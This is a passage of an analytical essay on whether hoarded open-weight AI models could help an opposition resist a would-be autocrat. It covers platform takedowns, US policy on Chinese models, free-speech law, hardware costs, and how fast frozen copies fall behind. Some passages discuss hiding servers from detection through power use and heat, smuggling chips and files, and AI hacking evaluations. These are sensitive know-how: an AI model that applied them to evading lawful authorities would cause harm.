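These probabilities are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, a thousand more copies in the same three countries would not change the odds of survival, while one copy in a fourth country that the entrencher has only an even chance of controlling would more than double them. The risks to different copies are also linked in other ways. If there is a 20% chance of an event that removes every copy, such as a worldwide ban that all governments enforce ruthlessly, the chance that at least one copy survives cannot exceed 80%.

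Public copies of open-weight models are less independent than they look, because most people get them from a few hosting platforms, chiefly Hugging Face, an American company, and ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. An order from its own government could empty either platform. On a smaller scale, one notice took down 403 pages on GitHub that had looked like separate copies. If Hugging Face had to delete the Qwen derivatives it hosts, only those that somebody had saved elsewhere would remain.

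A ruler who controlled only the United States or only China could not close both platforms without the other government's help. That offers some protection, but perhaps less than the two countries' rivalry suggests. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Washington wanted to protect investment in American models, and Beijing had cause to worry about what the public might do with powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. The two governments could remove most public sources without coordinating.

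Closing the hosting platforms would not remove the copies already on drives, university servers and torrents. It would mainly hurt people who had not yet made a copy, probably including most members of a future opposition.

### Punishing use instead of seizing files

An entrencher doesn't need to find every copy if few people dare to use one. Instead of confiscating the files, it can suppress their use by punishing companies that host the model, businesses that build on it, or anybody who has it. The number of surviving copies is little help against suppression, because a model on ten million drives is still of limited use if people who run it openly lose their livelihood.

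Hosting companies are the easiest targets for a ban. Running a large model for many customers takes a data centre, whose owner has a known address, a bank account and usually government customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. This annoys officials who want American AI to dominate, but much of the everyday use of Chinese models therefore depends on companies that the US government can regulate.

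Ethan Mollick, who studies AI use at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has argued that a ban on corporate use would work. That seems right for sizable companies, which have auditors, insurers and lawyers, and which any dismissed employee can report. The saving from a cheaper model is small beside a large fine or the loss of a government contract. Tom's Hardware called an outright US ban on downloadable models nearly impossible to enforce. Both can be true, because a ban can stop businesses from using the models even if people keep copies at home.

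Possession is the hardest to police, and bans on it are the most intrusive. The harshest proposal in Congress, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, came close to such a ban. Senator Hawley introduced it in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, exports of American AI to China, and much joint research. Wilful violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. On a plain reading, downloading Qwen or DeepSeek from a Chinese website would count as an import. How the ban would apply to a copy already on an American's drive, or to one that an American made from it, is less clear. Congress has not passed the bill.

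### The restrictions Washington weighed in 2026

In 2025, Trump administration officials discussed four measures less restrictive than Hawley's, but officials who disliked regulation blocked them all, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The first would have added Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. Under the second, security agencies would have published a warning about the laboratories. The third, a presidential order, would have barred American companies from hosting Chinese models unless they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. For the fourth, the Commerce Department drafted rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

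The US government again considered blacklisting Chinese companies in 2026. By June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred others to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Kimi K3's launch in July strengthened the position of officials who wanted restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy head, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and blacklisting were possible. Five officials and industry figures told the New York Times that the options included barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White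 House bans*.

None of these measures involved searching anyone's computer. The condition on hosting is perhaps the cleverest, since it bans nothing. But no company can honestly guarantee the security of a model whose training data it has never seen, and accepting unlimited liability for one would be reckless, so most hosts would remove it. The Entity List would also work largely by making companies cautious. It governs what people send to a listed company, so it isn't obvious that downloading free files from one would break the rules, but few corporate lawyers would want to take the risk.

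A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that something "slower and more durable" was happening instead of a ban, through purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI strategist expected regulation by "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). An entrencher could use all of these methods early, while courts and newspapers still functioned, because none looks like censorship. They would also be hard to reverse, since companies that have rebuilt their systems around an approved model rarely have a reason to switch back.

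The plans have stalled for now. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied hard against restrictions, fearing that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their lead. The administration turned to making American models more competitive. In a letter at the end of July, Senator Tom Cotton commended the administration's existing efforts but still urged the commerce secretary to take "prompt action". In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, but it does not settle the question of Chinese models. By mid-October the government had blacklisted no Chinese laboratory over distillation, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases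 and new technical defences by American companies.

Widespread commercial use protected open models more than the difficulty of recall did, because large companies depended on the models and could reach the White House directly. This protection lasts only while a government needs those companies' goodwill. A ruler could also win the companies over by exempting their own models and banning everyone else's.

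### Obstacles to a ban

A general ban would be hard to draft, even for a determined government. The Atlantic Council asked how a ban on Chinese open models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. All three cases are common. People could evade a law that covers only the original files by fine-tuning a model slightly and renaming it. If the law also covers derivatives, companies need to know the ancestry of every model they use, and many developers don't record it. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement such a ban.

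A ban would also deprive the government's own side of useful tools. Uren argues against an outright ban by citing Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in, and adds that American companies like Chinese models because they are cheap and the companies can run them on their own hardware. A government that expects more such attacks has some reason not to ban the models. But an entrencher could license them to trusted security firms and forbid them to everyone else.

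Export controls fit published weights badly, because the files can be shared by torrent without passing through customs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". An article on the legal site Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check every recipient's identity, ending open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Another article on the site observes that the spread of Chinese open models is far harder to contain than that of physical goods.

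The US Constitution may protect released copies more than practical difficulty does, though lawyers disagree about how much. American appeals courts held around 2000 that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions to a machine. People learn little from reading half a trillion numbers. An opposing article on Lawfare argues that a language model is a model of human expression and has a clear claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, any restriction would face strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. The article concedes that the point is contestable.

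Other lawyers take a middle position. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission to publish, and American courts are very suspicious of such rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but wants any licensing system to include free-speech safeguards.

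These free-speech arguments mostly concern publishing. They would help much less if a contractor lost federal work for using Qwen, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys and from whom. They also depend on independent judges, whom anyone trying to entrench their power would try to remove. Free-speech law probably helps a reserve most while courts still function and people can publish and copy weights without fear.

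Governments have so far tended not to restrict published weights. The short-lived US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published ones. The White House framework of 2026 takes a similar approach, and China's draft export rules of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public. Officials may have judged that recall was hopeless, or may not have wanted it. Governments could remove any of these exemptions later, and the exemptions don't limit what a government may do to people who use the weights.

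### What people could still do in secret

Keeping a copy would be easy even under a strict ban. The files fit on a portable drive, and encryption hides whether a file contains weights or family videos. Sending a terabyte over a monitored network is riskier, but people can carry drives instead. Cubans have long done this with the *paquete semanal*, a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, programmes and software that couriers distribute across the island on hard drives. The comparison has limits because the Cuban authorities largely tolerate the *paquete*, and its compilers stay out of politics to preserve that tolerance.

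North Korea is closer to the worst case. A 2020 law punishes watching South Korean films with years of forced labour and distributing them with penalties up to death. Smuggled films still circulate on memory cards, so even this law has not allowed the state to confiscate every copy. But people watch them alone or with family they trust. A film is still useful that way, but an opposition would need a model for joint work such as planning, translating and checking software, and each additional person who knows about it could be an informer.

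Small models would suit these conditions best, since they run on a laptop that looks like any other. The strongest models need specialised machines that are expensive and hard to hide. A ban on corporate use would make these machines harder to hide over time, because a rack of AI chips running Kimi K3 is much more conspicuous in a country where no company may run one than in a country where thousands do. The ban would also leave fewer people with experience of running such models and fewer programmers maintaining the software.

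Exiles in a country the entrencher does not control could run a large model openly and give people at home access through encrypted connections. Those users would again depend on a distant service, but if the weights are public, groups in several countries could each run a copy, so blocking or threatening one would leave the others running. The entrencher could still cut foreign connections or punish people for using them. If its power extended to every country with suitable data centres, only hidden copies would remain.

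## What it takes to run a copy

Premise 2 is right that whoever has a copy needs no one's permission to run it, but they also need a computer with enough fast memory. For the strongest open models, such a computer costs about as much as a house.

### Memory for the weights

A computer runs a model quickly only if all the weights are in fast memory, because it needs them again for every word fragment it produces. A simple rule gives the space they take up:

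memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte. At 16 bits per weight, a billion weights take up 2 gigabytes (GB). Storing each weight in 8 bits halves this, and using 4 bits halves it again. The last column below shows the total size divided by the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip specialised for AI).

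| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 4 | 4.1 GB | None, a laptop is enough |

The actual files of the 4-bit models are somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply, because developers keep some parts at higher precision. DeepSeek stores V4's "experts" in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. The preview of V4 Pro came to 865 GB, according to *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, an online summary of the release. The chip maker AMD (2026) added up the parts of Kimi K3 and got 1,561 GB, which would require 20 accelerators of 80 GB each instead of 18.

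The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed to run a model but not the memory. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process each word fragment, choosing 16 of 896 experts in each layer that has them. The next fragment may need different experts, so AMD keeps all of them in memory.

Lower precision reduces a model's quality somewhat. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so compressing a finished model means rounding every weight to one of a few values. The errors are small, but they add up over dozens of layers. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company limited the loss by training K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the training could compensate for the rounding.

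Further compression would not make K3 small enough to run on a home computer. Even at one bit per weight, it would need 350 GB, more than the combined memory of ten of the best gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also warns that more extreme compression tends to greatly reduce output quality.

### Memory for the work

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It stores intermediate results for every word fragment so far in a KV cache, so the computer doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new fragment. The cache usually grows with the length of the text. The software that runs the model also needs some memory.

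Epoch AI calculated how large a model can fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. A cache for about 8,000 word fragments takes roughly 7 GB and the software another 2 GB. The remaining 23 GB or so can hold a model of about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each. But models that reason step by step often write 20,000 fragments for one answer, and the cache then grows to about 16 GB. By the same formula, the largest model that fits then has about 25 billion weights.

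### Machines for the largest models

AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X accelerators. The weights took up 205 GB of the roughly 309 GB of memory on each accelerator. A test on 1,319 school mathematics problems showed that the model ran correctly, but AMD published no speeds.

Other suppliers recommend more hardware. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, sets a minimum of eight of the newest accelerators and recommends several servers for real traffic. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* describes set-ups with 16 recent accelerators or 32 older ones for each running copy. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more. The larger set-ups are mostly meant for serving many customers efficiently, so a small group could manage with the minimum.

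The minimum is still expensive. The American seller Exxact has listed a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at $413,237 before tax and delivery. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* gives a rough vendor estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for Nvidia's own version. According to Nvidia, that version has 2.1 terabytes of accelerator memory, so K3 fits with some room to spare.

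Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly what a dozen American homes use on average. Running it all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would use about $18,000 of electricity, far less than the purchase price. Moonshot's recommended set-up is closer to a full rack of 72 accelerators. A liquid-cooled rack of this kind draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300 vs. DGX GB300*.

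Storing the models is much easier than running them. All five models in the table would fit on one four-terabyte drive, which costs a few hundred dollars at most. Many thousands of people could therefore keep copies of the largest models, while only companies, universities, governments and a few wealthy individuals could run them at full speed on their own machines. Anyone else could rent a server by the hour, but would then depend on a cloud company again.

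### Running a large model slowly

People who accept low speed can use much cheaper machines. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes an older two-processor server with a large amount of ordinary memory and some graphics cards to assist. The post includes no measurements of this design.

The speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read the weights. Going by the sizes AMD lists, it must read about 140 GB of K3's weights for each word fragment: about 26 GB for the chosen experts and the rest for parts the model uses every time. The old server's sixteen memory channels deliver at most about 410 GB per second in total, so it could produce no more than three fragments per second. If graphics cards held the parts in constant use, ordinary memory would have to supply only the 26 GB, and the limit would rise to about fifteen, though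 real speeds would be lower in both cases.

At three tokens (word fragments) per second, a model takes several minutes to write a one-page letter, which is fast enough for someone who needs a translation or a plan. But a model working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps and checking its own results, can easily write 100,000 tokens. That would take more than nine hours, which is far too slow for a defender watching a network for intruders.

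### One copy and many agents

A fast server can run several agents on one set of weights. Each time it reads the weights, it adds a fragment to every agent's text, so another agent takes little extra time until the server runs out of memory or computing capacity. But each agent needs its own cache. On AMD's server, the weights leave about 104 GB free on each accelerator, and a task with a million fragments of text uses about 15 GB of that. The server therefore has room for six such tasks at once, or several dozen with texts a tenth as long.

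The number of copies an actor can run makes a large difference to work that can be split up. If checking a program for security flaws takes an agent an hour, an opposition movement with six agents would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to check 6,000 programs. A regime with 6,000 agents could check them all in one hour, so it could find and repair its own flaws long before the opposition reached most of them, even if both used the same model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 makes the same point about a conflict between the United States and China, where the number and quality of each side's chips would determine how many copies it could run and how fast.

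A group that buys one server and hides it also falls behind everyone who keeps buying. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold rate held for two years, the server's share of the world's capacity to run agents would shrink by a factor of about 21, however many copies of the weights survived.

### Seizing the machines instead of the files

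An entrencher who cannot find the files may still find the machines that run them. A portable drive in a drawer uses no power, but an eight-accelerator server turns about 15 kilowatts of electricity into heat, as much as ten room heaters running constantly. Its fans are loud, and its supplier will have a record of the sale. Police have long used electricity records and escaping heat to find indoor cannabis farms. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that American police need a warrant to point a heat camera at a home, but an entrencher could ignore such a ruling.

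A single server can still be hidden, because a bakery, a workshop or a busy row of car chargers uses as much electricity. A 142-kilowatt rack with liquid cooling is much harder to explain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because of cooling and other equipment. The capacity to run thousands of agents would therefore be the easiest part of a reserve to find.

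Seizing hardware also does more lasting damage than seizing files. A group that loses a drive can copy the files again from a friend in a few hours, and one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. If the group loses a server, it has to find another $400,000 and someone willing to sell, because a surviving server can't be copied.

Replacement chips come from very few places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and that three companies make most of the special memory they need. Governments with influence over these companies could cut off an opposition's supply without searching any buildings. China's Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, so Washington and Beijing would probably have to cooperate to close every source.

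Smuggling limits this control, though perhaps less than you would expect from its scale. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. But the buyers had to evade only a foreign government, and once the chips arrived they could run in ordinary data centres. People opposing their own government would have to hide the chips for as long as they used them.

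### Small models on ordinary computers

Supporters of a reserve have a good answer to much of this, because small models keep improving and nobody can easily seize every laptop and gaming computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card take to match the best models of any kind, by comparing the trends in their test scores. The card cost under $2,500 at the time.

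| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, in which people choose between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

An 8-billion-weight Qwen model released in May 2025, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, answered 61% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60% seven months earlier. At 4 bits, the Qwen model takes up about 4.4 GB, so it runs on an ordinary laptop.

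The delay is probably longer in real use. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The longest delay in the table fits this warning, since it comes from the only measure based on people's preferences, but small models were also catching up fastest on that measure. The calculation also assumed short texts, and longer ones leave less memory for the model. But people who accept slower answers can run somewhat larger models than Epoch allowed for.

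Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the organisation's work on the subject, reports that open models of any size have trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, but it has no newer measurement for consumer hardware. The closest thing to an update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence*, published in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion weights, scored 42 on the evaluator's index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. Both can run on a MacBook when compressed. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, so the lag is within Epoch's range, but the small models matched GPT-5 only at reduced effort.

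The small models did much worse on facts. On a test that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 scored −42 and Gemma −45, against −10 for both settings of GPT-5. Artificial Analysis attributes this to size, since a model with fewer weights can recall less, and more reasoning does not make up for it. This weakness would affect people cut off from the internet most, because they could not check an invented detail about a medicine or a radio. They could partly compensate by keeping reference works on the same drive and having the model search them.

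Test scores are also a poor guide to when a small model becomes useful for real work. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, the developer Toni Sagrista Selles describes trying Qwen3.5, Gemma and other models on consumer hardware without getting anything very productive out of them. That changed with the next version, Qwen3.6, whose 27-billion- and 35-billion-parameter models run easily on common graphics cards. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that small models can score well on tests some time before they become useful.

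Further progress seems likely. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, so a gaming computer might then be enough for serious security work. Epoch's measured delay would imply a shorter wait. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold per year. Some of that fall comes from more efficient models, which help someone with an old computer, but some comes from better chips and economic forces, which don't make that computer any faster.

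A hidden laptop benefits from these gains only if someone brings it a newer model, but the files are small enough to smuggle. At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up about 15 GB and fits on the kind of memory card used to smuggle South Korean films into North Korea.

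## How quickly a copy falls behind

Premise 3 holds that released copies stay capable enough to matter in a struggle with an entrencher. At release, the best open-weight models are about two to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the model and the test. But a frozen copy doesn't improve as closed models do, so after a year or two its age matters much more than its initial lag.

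### Measuring the lag

Most evaluators measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open model, then counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models from different years.

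Other evaluators have used different models and tests. Epoch AI combines many standard tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

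| Evaluator and date | Open model | Test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leaders | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leaders | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
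| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model | General index | 175 days |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train the model on similar tasks. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of them use private questions. On those tests as a whole, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old.

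The individual scores fit this explanation. V4 Pro scored 96–97% in three mathematics competitions, nearly matching GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a restricted-access set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that

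chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and looks for the values that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI uses for publication, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks also shows open models trailing closed ones. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score threshold, with thresholds usually set every 5%. The recent lag is 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones.

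Private tests may exaggerate the lag, however. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score. CAISI reduced this risk by running V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to be ahead, and outsiders can't check its private tests without seeing the questions.

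Measurement error is large compared with the lag. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch also found that the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals about nine months of progress. Some errors probably affect all models alike and cancel out when models are compared. Still, the difference between Epoch's estimates of the lag, three months in 2025 and four months in 2026, is too small to mean much.

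Test scores can also miss differences that users notice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that Kimi might score higher on their own mix of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time of the era before, taking about 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On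 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index until the lag reached zero on that date. Dborin warned that this was only one measure, and that the average lag across 18 measures had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

### Hacking

Hacking ability is especially important because an opposition may have to defend its own computers and might want to break into the regime's. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

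AISI also let the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stay on track through a long task. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, at about $46 a run against $85, so its users could afford more attempts.

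Sudden advances in closed models can make the lag in months misleading. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Soon afterward, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the open model K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, six more than GLM-5.2, while the best closed models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

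The two institutes also asked the models to write attacks for 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The best closed models could run any code they liked on the target in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. K3 still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for partial progress. The institutes gave no lag in months, and an average lag would hide K3's failure to run code of its choice on the target, the ability that matters most to an attacker.

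AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone else has an open model that can exploit them. Someone trying to entrench their own power would get the same head start over the opposition if they controlled the closed models.

### The age of a copy

If a copy is released L months behind the closed frontier and gets no further training, it is L + t months behind after t months. This holds at any speed of progress, because the date when closed models reached the copy's level is fixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

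A two-year-old copy is 28 months behind (4 + 24) using Epoch's lag of four months, and 32 months behind using CAISI's lag of eight. The evaluators' disagreement therefore matters little for old copies, but much more for people who receive every new release. If open models come out four months behind and a new one appears every three months, these people are always between four and seven months behind.

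How much ability 28 months represent does depend on the speed of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap is

14 × 28 ÷ 12 ≈ 33 points.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 32 points higher on Epoch's index than the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. An opposition with a two-year-old copy would be like someone using GPT-4 against an adversary with GPT-5.5.

By the same formula, a four-month lag should equal a gap of about 5 points, but Epoch measured an average gap of 8, probably because closed models advance in jumps. If the best closed model scores 150 in January and a new one scores 158 in April, an open model that reaches 150 in May is four months behind the January model but 8 points below the current leader. Adding two years of progress to 8 points instead of 5 gives a gap of 36 points instead of 33, so the choice of starting gap makes little difference for an old copy.

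METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla calculated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. When an open model is released, closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7 times as long. If the doubling continues at the same pace, two years later they would handle tasks 2^(28.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 36 times as long as a copy of that open model can. If the copy can handle an eight-hour task, closed models would by then handle tasks of about seven working weeks.

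### If progress speeds up

If closed models gained 14 points in the first year after a copy's release and 28 in the second, the two-year-old copy would be about 47 points behind, instead of about 33 if they had gained 14 points each year. The copy would be 28 months behind in both cases.

The most striking sign of such an acceleration comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

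OpenAI used text from its own code for this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next fragment of text) had been falling by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

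But models do not necessarily become useful seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's data also show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. These two models are 28 points apart on Epoch's index. A copy could therefore become badly outdated even if newer models had almost the same pretraining loss.

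The recent drop may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that the reason is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

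METR separately estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though it was unsure why (EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. On this view, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

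The table shows both rates for a copy that was four months behind at release. The two indices may not use exactly the same units, so the last column is only a rough upper estimate.

| Age of the copy | Months behind | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 year | 16 | 19 | 39 |
| 2 years | 28 | 33 | 68 |
| 3 years | 40 | 47 | 97 |

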